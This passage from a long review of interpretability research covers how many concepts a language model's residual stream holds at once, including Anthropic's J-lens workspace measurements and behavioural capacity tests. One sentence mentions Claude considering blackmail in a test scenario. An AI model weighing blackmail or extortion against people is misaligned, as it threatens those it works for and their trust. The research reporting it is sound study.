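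Some features may also need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work by Engels and others that found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. A circle suits something that repeats, such as the days of the week, because Sunday can lie next to Monday. The circle takes two dimensions. A sparse autoencoder could give each day its own feature, which would add seven to the repertoire and one to k. It could instead describe the same day by its two coordinates, which would usually add two to k.

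### How much of the width the activations use

Researchers can also measure how many dimensions the vectors use without dividing them into features. The usual measure is the participation ratio, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) defines as

(v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …)

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions, the perpendicular directions that statisticians use to summarise how data vary. If all d directions have the same variance, the ratio is d. If only one direction varies, it is 1.

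Dominant directions drastically reduce the participation ratio. Suppose one direction in a stream of width 4,096 accounts for 99% of the variance, and the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the other 4,095. The participation ratio is then 1.02, even though every dimension is in use. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) applies a similar measure to the MLP activations of a model with 2 billion parameters, and finds that by about the tenth layer they effectively use less than 5% of their width. This does not mean that the other 95% could be removed.

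The dominant direction seems to have a function. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 million and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for their output. Massive activations formed again inside that channel, which should have removed them if they were a side effect of using one stream for everything.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) compares effective dimension across eighteen models with widths from 2,880 to 8,192. Guda removed the direction of the token the model was about to predict and split the rest of the vector into parts by how much they varied between prompts. In the ten instruction-tuned models, tested on 224 prompts, the most variable part had an effective dimension of about 4 and the next about 10. The remainder, which spans thousands of dimensions, had an effective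 dimension between 33 and 65. None of these numbers grew with width. In the remainder, the effective dimension was 36 and 43 for the two widest models, and 48 and 65 for the two narrowest. Changing the task had a much larger effect, with 96 varied story openings raising the effective dimension of the most variable part from about 4 to 14.

Guda concludes that extra width gives a model more room but not a higher effective dimension. The prompts are too few and too similar to establish this in general. They were 16 versions each of 14 questions, and the resulting 224 vectors can't vary along more than 223 directions. Low-variance directions can also matter, since disrupting them still damaged the models' output. Guda does cite one result from a different method. Cheng and colleagues estimated dimension from the distances between neighbouring vectors and got about 10 for three OPT models with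 widths from 1,024 to 4,096.

Even a perfect measurement of effective dimension wouldn't give k, the number of features active at once, because effective dimension describes how vectors vary across many texts, while k describes a single vector. For example, if a model had a million equally common features in random directions and only one was ever active at a time, k would be 1 but the participation ratio would be close to the full width.

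### Do wider models have more active features?

The output directions of vocabulary tokens, which researchers can read directly from the final matrix, overlap less in wider models. By the trend Liu and colleagues measured, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 halves the typical overlap. With the same features active, each readout in the wider model would have half the interference.

The evidence is weaker for features inside the model because their directions come from autoencoders. If k is wrong, the autoencoder mixes features and the measured overlap rises, even though the model has not changed. Comparing two widths would require the correct k for each model.

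No published study seems to estimate the number of active features without fixing it in advance and compare it across widths. *Qwen-Scope* covers widths of 2,048, 4,096 and 5,120, but fixes the number of active features at k = 50 or 100 for all three. For its dense models, the simple rule d/(8 ln N) gives limits of about 25, 46 and 57 features. The choice of 50 or 100 doesn't show that the models exceed these limits, because the rule assumes equally strong features, and weak features add little interference.

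Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes in the GPT-4 family, with k fixed at 32. The larger models needed a larger dictionary to reach the same error. They may have had more features in total, more features active at once, or both, and an experiment with fixed k can't distinguish these. The models also differed in more than width. A more direct test would be to train models that differ only in width on the same data, then estimate k for each using the overlap minimum of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

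### Active features and available contents

Even an exact value of k would count many features that no one would call contents of thought. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of the token "Canada", whose vector might combine features for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The last two concern only the word. Many other features are grammatical. In Gemma 2 2B, *SLAM* found features for word forms mainly in early layers, and features for sentence structure and tense somewhat later. *ADAPT* (2026) notes that some features in the same model respond only to specific tokens, while others respond to many tokens with the same function or meaning.

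These studies don't measure what share of the active features do this kind of bookkeeping. The share is probably large, given that Claude's word-linked directions, which Anthropic compares to a workspace, account for at most a tenth of the variance.

One test by Gao and colleagues comes closer to measuring how widely a model uses a feature. They removed one feature at a time from a middle-to-late layer of GPT-2 and recorded how the scores for every possible next token changed, at that position and later ones. The effect was as concentrated as if 10–14% of the scores had changed equally and the rest had stayed the same, compared with 60% when they removed a single coordinate of the residual stream.

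A feature that has a narrow effect in one text may still be available for other purposes. When researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside Claude, they needed four different questions to show that four computations could use the same representation. Autoencoder counts come from text in which nobody varies the question, so a feature that the model could use to answer all four questions adds one to k, as does a feature that only helps it place the next comma.

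## How many reportable concepts Claude holds at once: the J-space measurements

Counting the active features in a vector does not show which of them the model could report or reason with. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic instead looked for directions in Claude's residual stream that make the model more likely to say a particular word, then measured how many were active at once. One method gives about 25, and another gives between one and six.

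Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers examined 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them on a scale from 0 to 100, so "layer 38" lies 38% of the way through the model.

### The Jacobian lens

Suppose we add a tiny amount to the residual stream at one position in layer 50. The change passes through all the later layers and slightly alters the final vectors at that position and at later ones, and with them the scores for the next token. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. Gurnee and colleagues calculated one for each layer and averaged it over many texts:

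J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the vector at position t in the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) is the final vector at the same position or a later one. If the stream has d dimensions, J is a d × d matrix. Each entry is the average change in one coordinate of h_final(t′) per unit change in one coordinate of h(t). The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, and the sequences resemble Claude's training text.

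If U is the matrix that produces the final token scores, each row of the product UJ is a direction in the chosen layer that belongs to one token. The researchers call these directions J-lens vectors. To read a residual-stream vector h, they calculate

token probabilities = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

where norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the dot product of h with its J-lens vector, which is the simple linear readout again, applied to the whole vocabulary.

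The averaging matters because a direction can have different effects in different texts. Strengthening the "lightning" direction might raise the score for "thunder" in a story about a storm and for "charger" in a text about phones. Averaging over a thousand texts mostly cancels such effects and leaves the direction's general effect, which is to make the model more likely to output "lightning" now or later. An older method, the logit lens, applies U directly to the earlier vector, as if the later layers changed nothing. It finds much of the same content in late layers but produces mostly noise in earlier ones.

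In one test, the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top readouts were "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" in later layers, then "seven" in still later ones. Claude wrote none of these words. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the next piece of "crookedly".

In general, the readouts are mostly noise up to about layer 38 and give only the next token after about layer 92. The researchers treat the layers in between as the workspace, but they can't rule out that earlier layers also carry reportable content in a form the lens fails to read.

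### Are these directions widely available?

The method guarantees that J-lens vectors have some connection to speech, but the model might not reason with them. To test whether it does, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position. When they did this in enough layers, accuracy on questions that need an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero, while scores for sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when Claude could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

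The weights support the same conclusion. Within the workspace band, the next MLP amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and a small group of attention heads copies them from one position to another. When researchers planted a concept in the user's message and asked Claude whether it noticed an implanted thought, Claude named the concept in 54% of trials. Disabling those attention heads, which make up 1% of the heads in the band, lowered the rate to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads did not lower it.

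A further experiment compared the J-lens part of a concept with the rest. The researchers recorded the average vector for a concept, such as a sport, and split it into a sum of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The sum typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked Claude to think of an item in a category and name it, and swapped the representation of its choice for that of another item. Swapping the J-lens part put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder, scaled to the same strength.

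These results make J-lens vectors better candidates for available contents than the average autoencoder feature. They don't show that every active J-lens vector is available in this sense, because the strongest tests used concepts that the researchers chose or planted.

### A union of cones

Claude's vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors are in superposition. In the early layers they occupy a small part of the space. They spread out around the start of the workspace band, and from there on they span most of the stream. Enough of them together can form nearly any vector, so defining the workspace as everything that J-lens vectors can add up to would not be useful.

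Gurnee and colleagues instead allow only a few vectors at a time, and only positive amounts of each. They call the set of reachable points the J-space. For example, with five arrows pointing in different directions in three-dimensional space, the points reachable with one arrow form five rays, and those reachable with two form ten flat wedges, one between each pair of arrows. Although the five arrows span all three dimensions, a point picked at random almost never lies on a wedge.

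In general, each choice of k vectors gives a k-dimensional cone, and the J-space is the union of all these cones. With k = 25 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there would be about 6 × 10⁹⁹ cones. The J-space part of an activation is the point closest to it on any of the cones, and the remainder is the part outside the J-space.

The J-space is therefore not confined to a few dimensions of the stream, and it shares all its dimensions with features outside it. If only a few J-lens vectors are active together, a lack of dimensions can't be the reason.

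### Occupancy

To count the active J-lens vectors, the researchers rebuilt each activation with a search procedure that adds one J-lens vector at a time and adjusts the amounts to bring the sum as close as possible to the activation. Almost any extra direction reduces the error a little, so they ran the same procedure with random directions and stopped counting when the next J-lens vector improved the fit by less than a random direction did. They call the resulting number the occupancy.

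Occupancy is close to zero in the first third of the model, then rises to a plateau of about 25. This figure is a median over many positions and varies with the text. The data determine it more than they determine most autoencoder counts, but it still depends on a comparison with random directions, and content too weak to stand out from them counts as absent.

The share of variance mentioned earlier, at most a tenth at any layer, is what these vectors explain beyond what random directions would. Claude needs the remaining activity to write grammatical text, but much of it seems to be of a different kind. Gurnee and colleagues found that at most about 15% of a sparse autoencoder's features lined up closely with a few J-lens vectors and did more than trigger the next word. The features that lined up least were mostly for bookkeeping, such as one that marks the first digit of a page range in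 an academic citation.

What enters the J-space also depends on the task. Claude read the same passage under two different instructions. When asked to say when the events took place, it had the word "past" in its readouts during the passage. When asked only to continue the text, it used the correct tense, but "past" never appeared in the readouts. An occupancy of 25 therefore measures how much Claude typically puts into the J-space and doesn't show how much more would fit.

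### Lists of eighty words

A more direct way to test capacity is to present many items and check which remain. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude comma-separated lists of 80 words and applied the J-lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it was among the top 25 readouts in at least one layer of the workspace band.

When Claude read lists of unrelated words, about six of the words read so far were present in the J-space at any comma. This number stayed flat as the list grew, with older words dropping out as new ones arrived. At layer 79 alone, only one or two were present. The researchers conclude that different layers can hold different words, which raises the total. Similarly, when Claude calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 at successively deeper layers.

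Lists drawn from one category gave a very different result. After only one word, "shark", the readouts included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". Within the first few items, they included nearly all 80 words in the category, even those Claude had not yet read.

| What the researchers counted | What qualifies as present | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors at one layer | Improves the reconstruction more than a random direction | about 25 |
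| Unrelated list words, whole workspace band | In the top 25 at any layer | about 6 |
| Unrelated list words, layer 79 only | In the top 25 at that layer | 1 or 2 |
| List words from one category, whole workspace band | In the top 25 at any layer | nearly all 80 |

The researchers interpret the last row as Claude representing the shared category through the words that belong to it. Claude can't have held 80 separate items, since it hadn't seen most of them. Overlap between directions may explain much of this result. Suppose "shark" is the only active concept, with strength 1, and the J-lens vector for "whale" overlaps with that for "shark" by 0.6. "Whale" then gets a readout of 0.6, well above any unrelated word, even though it wasn't added to the vector. The search used to measure occupancy would pick "shark", subtract it and find nothing left. This difference between the methods is one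 reason the first row of the table isn't directly comparable with the others.

When the category changed, words from the old category quickly disappeared from the readouts. In a list of eight animals followed by eight colours, colour words dominated the readouts after a single colour. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each block's words stayed in the readouts throughout the block, often long after Claude had read them, and disappeared within the first few words of the next block. Because the words had persisted while Claude read the rest of their own block, their disappearance was due to the change of category rather than the number of words read.

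This looks like a limited store in which new contents displace old ones, but a word can also drop out of the top 25 because others have become stronger, even if its own strength hasn't changed. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern with other cut-offs, so it is unlikely to be specific to the number 25, but those cut-offs also depend on rank. Distinguishing the two explanations would require tracking the strength of each old word as new ones arrive.

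Claude also had little reason to keep the words, because it was only reading the list. If a later question required one of them, Claude could still use attention to retrieve it from its original position. The figure of six is therefore better evidence of how many words Claude holds by default than of the most it could hold.

### Two mental tasks at once

In another experiment, Claude had to copy a fixed sentence while concentrating on either two concepts (citrus fruits and farm animals) or a concept and a calculation (citrus fruits and 3² − 2). The researchers found the tokens where words from one task were among the top ten readouts, and measured how often words from the other task were also in the top ten. They compared this with how often it would happen if the two tasks had no effect on each other, which they calculated using prompts that contained only one of the tasks.

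With two concepts, the second was present 46% of the time, compared with 53% in the control, so the two barely interfered. At one token, citrus words and animal words alternated in the ranking. With a concept and a calculated answer, the second was present 9% of the time, compared with 29% in the control. These two mostly appeared at different points in the sentence, with citrus words at one token and the answer at another.

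Gurnee and colleagues found that each task's content still reached the top five readouts somewhere in the copied sentence in most trials. The largest drop was for the answer to the calculation, from 95% of trials when it was the only task to 72% when Claude also had to think of a concept. This drop is probably too small to account for the separation. It would have lowered the 29% to about 22%, not 9%, unless the answer also occupied fewer tokens in the trials where it did appear.

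Fruit and animals shared a token more easily than a workspace with room for exactly one content would allow. Replacing farm animals with a small sum made a large difference, which doesn't fit well with a purely graded limit in which every content takes up about the same room. The researchers suggest that a task's difficulty may decide whether it can share a position. Another possible explanation is that a calculation, with its intermediate results and words such as "equals" and "answer", fills more of the top ten than a concept does and so pushes the other task down the ranking.

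The limit seems to apply to a single position more than to the whole text. Claude kept most of both tasks by using different tokens for each. This wouldn't help if a single step had to combine the two results, which the experiment never required.

### Inputs halfway between two countries

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether contents enter the J-space gradually or all at once, as the neural version of workspace theory demands. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's starting vector with a mixture of two:

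(1 − α) × country B + α × country A

They used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences and moved α from 0 to 1. For each layer they then measured where the resulting vector h(α) lay between the two pure cases:

share = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers it rose smoothly with α, so a half-and-half input gave a half-and-half representation. From about layer 38, the vector stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them at some value of α. If the share followed the mixture exactly, α would have to change by 0.8 to move it from 0.1 to 0.9. The required change became much smaller between about layers 21 and 42.

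Averages could hide a mix of outcomes, so the researchers also looked at individual sentences at the value of α where the input was most ambiguous. In the early layers, most shares were near one half. About halfway through the model, the shares for the J-space part had settled near 0 or 1 in most sentences, while those for the rest of the vector were often still in between. By the middle of the workspace band, the shares for both parts had settled near 0 or 1.

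Claude thus settles on one reading of an ambiguous word at about the depth where J-space contents first appear. The result is weaker evidence about capacity, because the two countries were alternative readings of a single word. A model that could hold fifty countries should still settle on the one the sister wants to visit. A test for a capacity limit would need two countries that both belong in the text, to see whether the presence of one in J-space prevents the other from appearing there.

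### What the 25 might consist of

Responding to the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) point out that 25 is well above most estimates of human working memory, which they put at three or four items. They suspect that the method inflates the number, because some of the active words are redundant and others may describe different aspects of a single object or scene. They suggest that the J-space may be best understood as containing one "state of mind" or context, not dozens of independent contents.

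Some of the later experiments respond to questions that Dehaene and Naccache raised about a draft. For example, they had proposed having Claude hold two concepts at once to see whether these interfered. Based on the list results, they estimate that the J-space holds one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total. They think it is not yet fully demonstrated that contents enter the J-space in an all-or-none way, and say it remains unclear whether its limits resemble those of the human workspace.

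Redundancy is a good explanation for the gap between 25 and the lower numbers, but the list experiment measured only how many list words were present. While reading "shark", Claude may also represent that it is looking at a list, that the list contains animals and that another item will follow, none of which would be included in the count.

The count can also be too low, because each J-lens vector stands for a single token and many concepts take several. When Claude was considering blackmail in a test scenario, the lens showed only "black" and "ext", the beginnings of "blackmail" and "extortion". Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. They built directions for about 12,700 common words by averaging activations from passages in which the word was about to appear. These directions identified "blackmail" and worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. The researchers also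 trained another model to propose phrases whose directions would add up to the activation. In Claude Haiku 4.5, these phrases explained 31% of the variance on average. This isn't directly comparable with the 10% for single tokens, because the researchers first rescaled the activations to even out the variance in different directions, but it suggests that the measured size of the workspace depends partly on the vocabulary used to describe it.

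The lens also can't show how the active words belong together, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might form one thought or three. The model presumably must represent these relations, which would take up some of its capacity without being included in the count.

### A workspace, or just efficient storage?

Two further responses accompany theirs in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long accept that some representations in Claude are available for report and reasoning in a way that most are not. They are less sure that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what effect it has. Some might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with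 creative writing, with little connection between the two groups.

If so, there might be no common store with a capacity to measure. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long count the small number of active vectors as a weak sign of integration. Claude may use many concepts that have no J-lens vector, and a vocabulary often contains several tokens for one concept, such as "Dog", "DOG" and "chien". The number of active vectors may therefore not track the number of concepts. They add that nobody yet knows how information enters the J-space, which Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge. Without knowing that, one can't say whether information stays out because there is no room or because nothing sends it in.

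The other response is by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He finds the evidence for a shared store of intermediate results convincing and calls it a working memory, but takes no position on whether it amounts to a global workspace. He would expect an efficient network to have such a store. If many circuits produce the concept "basketball" and many others use it, the simplest arrangement is for all of them to use the same direction for it, much as programs use a standard interface. A concept that passes only from one circuit to another doesn't need a shared direction.

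On this account, the number of active contents could be small because the computation needs few intermediate results at a time, without any competition for space. The flat count of six in the word lists fits this explanation, since Claude didn't need the other words for the task. The separation of the calculation from the held concept fits it less well, because Claude was instructed to do both.

Nanda and two junior colleagues also replicated part of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They found weak but positive effects when swapping the words the model was about to report, and had moderate success in getting it to hold a concept in mind. The layers formed bands, though less clearly than in Claude. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked. However, in two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept had less effect than swapping the answer, and the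 tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks the weaker model or mistakes in the replication could explain the failures.

The experiments he lists don't cover occupancy, word lists, paired tasks or blended inputs, so they support the existence of shared directions in another model but not the capacity figures. He is also not convinced of all the details in the part of the study that contains the capacity measurements, and suspects some may not hold in other models.

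Qwen's vocabulary contains single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean", and he observed these tokens in the readouts when the model processed an ambiguous sentence. An English vocabulary would need several tokens for the same thought, so the lens might miss it. Two models with identical contents could therefore have different measured occupancies because their vocabularies divide language differently.

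### Is the width of the stream the cause?

The J-lens vectors span most of the residual stream's dimensions, but only about 25 are active at once. Large models have thousands of dimensions, so far more vectors could be active without any overlap. The limit therefore can't come from each concept taking up one dimension until none are left. It could still come from interference between concepts, which would set in with far fewer concepts active.

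The experiments also show large differences within one model, whose width is fixed. One layer of Claude represents one or two unrelated list words but many related ones. Two held concepts share a token, but a concept and a calculation rarely do, and "past" enters the J-space after one question but not after another. Width alone can't explain these differences, though it might affect all the numbers in the same direction.

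Gurnee and colleagues did not vary residual-stream width in these experiments. They confirmed some of their main results on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and found that larger models tended to be better at holding a concept in mind on request, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width. They say they don't know whether a smaller model has an equally rich workspace, a proportionally smaller one or none.

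Combining the occupancy of 25 with the earlier formula, d/(8 ln N), doesn't give an estimate of Claude's width, which Anthropic doesn't publish. The formula describes the point at which simple readouts start to fail, whereas occupancy describes what Claude normally represents, and nothing indicates that Claude is near the point of failure. The result also depends on what else the vector contains. With a repertoire of 100,000 tokens, the formula gives 25 for a width of about 2,300 if the vector contains only the 25 words. If they account for only a tenth of its squared length and the rest points in random directions, the rest interferes as much as 225 further words would, and the required width rises to about 23,000.

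The J-lens would make a study of width fairly easy. It needs only ten short texts to outperform the older lenses, and Anthropic has released its code. Researchers could use it to measure occupancy in open models that differ in width and little else. However, the random directions used as a control would distort the comparison. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, the best of 100,000 random directions accounts for about half a percent of the variance by chance. At twice the width, it accounts for about half as much, so weaker contents would pass the test. Occupancy could then rise with width even if both models represented the same things equally strongly. A fair comparison would need the same minimum strength for every model and a test of whether each model can still use the contents that meet that minimum.

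## Behavioural tests: what happens when a model must handle several things at once

If the residual stream limits how many things a language model can use at once, the model should make more mistakes as the number of things grows. Many studies find such a decline, but it is rarely evidence about how much a single vector can hold, because in most tests each item keeps its own token position and the model can look it up through attention. A decline can also occur because attention selects the wrong position, because training included few similar tasks, or because the model fails to represent which features belong together.

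### Old values that interfere with new ones

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of key-value updates such as "visual art: Braque" and "tools: plunger". The stream covered 46 keys in random order, and each key received between 3 and 400 values. At the end, the model had to give the latest value of every key. Psychologists call the effect of older memories on newer ones proactive interference.

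The models ranged from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. A model that went from 100% at 3 updates to 0% at 400 would lose about 14 points per doubling. At 400 updates, the largest models still had fairly high accuracy, while all but one of the mid-sized models dropped to zero. Most wrong answers were older values of the same key, though at the highest loads the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

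Adding updates also lengthens the text, so Wang and Sun ran another version that kept the length fixed and varied how many of the 46 keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two keys, but was right less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46. Across 30 open models, larger models tended to resist interference better, but models with a longer maximum input did not.

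Wang and Sun conclude that models have a single limited capacity to resist interference, similar to human working memory, and lack the human ability to discard outdated information. Telling the models to forget earlier values hardly helped, but adding a fake exchange that presented the earlier updates as a finished task worked much better. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise did at 30 to 45. The old values were still in the text and the model's width was the same, so the limit depends heavily on how the model treats the earlier text.

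This test spreads the load over thousands of positions. Each value stays where the model read it, and the model writes its answers one after another, so it needs only one value at a time. The curve therefore doesn't show how many values fit into one vector.

The shape of the decline also depends on the order of the updates. When Wang and Sun presented the updates in strict sequence instead of shuffling them, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a load that differed between models, then dropped abruptly to almost zero. They call this a hard capacity limit. But shuffled updates produced a gradual decline in the same kind of task, so vector width alone can't explain the sudden drop.

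*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) also reports that performance collapsed suddenly at high loads when older information interfered with newer (proactive interference), but declined smoothly when newer information interfered with older. Older information interfered more in all 39 models tested, the reverse of the usual human pattern. A lack of room in a vector would not by itself explain why models favour the first values. *Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes proactive interference to attention, because every earlier token takes part in every attention computation and the standard transformer has no way to selectively exclude outdated ones.

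### Recalling one pair out of many

In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) used a test without updates. The model reads K pairs, each assigning a task to a name, then some irrelevant text, and must give the task for one of the names.

Ravulapalli and Chadha measured full recall curves for twelve models, all with at most 3 billion parameters, and found the load at which each model's recall was halfway between its score for a single pair and chance. This load grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.82, so doubling a model's size raised the load by about 77%. The fitted curves decline gradually, but Ravulapalli and Chadha note that they chose a smooth formula, so the fit can't rule out a sharper break. They also warn that a threshold can make a smooth decline look sudden.

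A coarser measurement included models of up to 12 billion parameters. In the Pythia family, recall fell below the halfway point at 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4 pairs as the models grew from 410 million to 12 billion parameters and their width from 1,024 to 5,120. In the Qwen2.5 family, the figures were 3, 10, 24 and 16 pairs for models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the test could not measure more than 24.

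The wider Pythia models also have more parameters and are mostly deeper, yet they gained almost nothing, which is good evidence that extra width doesn't automatically raise performance on this task. The difference between the families suggests that training matters, since models with older training recipes had a median of 3 pairs, compared with 16 for newer ones. However, the full recall curves showed no clear effect of the recipe once Ravulapalli and Chadha accounted for size, and only three of the models in that comparison were newer. The test also involves recalling one pair at a time, and the pairs remain at their own positions.

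### What goes wrong in the n-back task

Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 sequences of 24 letters, one letter at a time, and asked whether each letter matched the one n steps earlier. They measured performance by d′, which is 0 at chance and rises as the model better distinguishes matches from non-matches. At n = 3, d′ fell to about 1, their chosen threshold for the limit of working memory. Human performance also typically drops at n = 3, and they suggested that the model's limit might come from its architecture. GPT-4 did far better, but they did not test it beyond n = 3 because of the cost.

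One result from Gong and colleagues doesn't fit a simple limit on storage. In a spatial version of the task, GPT-3.5 did better when the grid had more squares, although a larger set of possible items should make simple readouts slightly less reliable. They suggest that the items interfered less with one another on a larger grid.

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) examined this interference inside 15 open models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Median d′ fell gradually, from 2.57 at n = 1 to 0.91 at n = 4 and 0.52 at n = 6. Most errors involved lures, which are letters that match an item at the wrong distance. At n = 2, the models wrongly reported a match for 79% of lures one step away from the correct distance, but only 4% of other non-matching letters.

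When a model missed a true match, its most important attention heads had usually attended to the correct item, so attention to a neighbouring item does not explain most of these misses. The heads attended elsewhere in only 16% of misses at n = 2, and in 7–8% at n = 3 and n = 4. In false alarms, the heads did usually attend to the lure, as expected of heads that search for a matching letter. Rejecting the lure requires information about how far back it appeared.

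The residual stream stored the distance of the matching letter, but this information was hardly available for the model's decision. A linear probe could distinguish matches from lures almost perfectly, scoring 1.00 at n = 2, where 0.5 is chance. The model's own preference between its two answers scored only 0.63.

Gong then changed the models' internal activity to see which kind of error mattered more.

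| Change | Median effect on d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the letter information from every earlier item except the target | +0.60 |
| Remove the same number of random directions | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter information | −1.54 |

Removing the other letters helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and n. In the largest model, it raised d′ from 1.60 to 3.38 at n = 3. These results are strong evidence that the letters of other items corrupt the decision and that imprecise attention plays only a small part.

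Information about each item's letter occupied 19 dimensions, in vectors with at least 512, so these results are not evidence that the vectors are full. The letters interfere because the model represents them along the same directions wherever they occur in the sequence. A wider vector would not change this unless the model also learned to use different directions for items at different distances. Removing the interference also helped larger models more, although one would expect it to help them less if their extra width had already reduced the problem.

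Small transformers trained only on the n-back task support this reading. A network with a single attention layer got worse as n grew, the same result that *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* had reported. When Gong used two layers and a residual stream, the decline disappeared. A tiny network can therefore learn to avoid a limit that affects a general model with 14 billion parameters, which suggests that training is part of the cause.

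### Several objects in one image

Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, struggle with scenes that contain many objects. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The models were always right when they had to find a green shape among red ones, even with 50 other objects. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added.

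In a counting task, models were very accurate with up to five objects, but their accuracy dropped sharply with six or more. People who have no time to count one by one reach their limit at about four to six objects. The comparison is loose because the prompt told the models to describe each object before giving the total, so they could work through the objects in turn.

Campbell and colleagues attribute these failures to the difficulty of binding colours to shapes when all objects share the same feature representations. In a third task, the models had to list all the objects in a scene. They made the most errors when objects shared features in ways that made false combinations likely. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle may report a yellow X.

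This explanation fits the search and description tasks better than the counting task. The models counted worst when all the objects had the same colour and shape, but swapping features between identical objects leaves them unchanged. The models must instead have failed to represent the objects separately, perhaps because they did not reliably link each one to its location.

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that vision-language models use an object's position as an index to link its features, and traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) attributed a newer model's errors on the search task to attention confusing objects with partly overlapping representations; the model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A drop in performance after five objects is a poor measure of how many objects fit into one vector, because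 these models usually represent an image with many vectors, one for each small patch, and the number of objects matters less than how similar they are.

Splitting the image also improved accuracy. In a visual analogy task with three pairs of objects, GPT-4v identified all the features correctly in 85% of cases when all three pairs were in one image and in 100% when each pair had its own image. The model's input contained the same objects in both conditions, but separate images gave it fewer opportunities to confuse them.

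### Several tasks in one prompt

The tests so far increase the number of similar items. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) instead combines two different tasks. The model reads a problem, then a sequence in which it must count something, and replies with both answers. The study measures how high the model can count reliably.

Adding irrelevant text of the same length had no effect on the two models tested. Adding a real second task lowered gemini-3.7-flash's counting limit for every problem involving grids or rows. When the second task was a grid problem, claude-sonnet-5 counted as well as before but got only 66–79% of the grid answers right. Two other kinds of problem lowered its counting limit by 28% and 29%. Most of these figures come from a single run per condition.

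The tasks compete, and performance can drop on either one. But the model processes them at different positions and gives the answers one after the other, so the competition need not take place within a single vector.

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, came closer to testing a single vector. They put examples of several tasks into one prompt. In one case, the examples were additions with the sum written in digits, English, French or Spanish, and the prompt ended with a new problem, 91 + 83, without indicating which form to use. Llama-3 70B assigned the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%, or 98% in total. These probabilities all come from the final vector at one position, so that vector must support all four answers.

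When Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters were given six arithmetic tasks at once, the larger models generally had more of the correct answers among their six most likely outputs. In Llama-3 8B, when the prompt mixed examples of different tasks, the vector representing the current task lay between the vectors for the individual tasks. Inserting a weighted average of two task vectors was enough to make the model give both answers substantial probability.

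The model can give only one of the four answers, and after the first token it usually continues with a single task, so the experiment doesn't test whether it could use four results together. Each additional task also has to lower the average probability of the others, because the probabilities add up to one however wide the vector is. A falling probability per task is therefore not evidence of interference.

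### Many search paths in one vector

Some models have to keep several contents in one vector and continue working with them. When an ordinary language model reasons step by step, it writes a token and uses that token's starting vector as its next input, which discards the rest of the final vector. In a method called continuous thought, the model uses the final vector itself as the next input.

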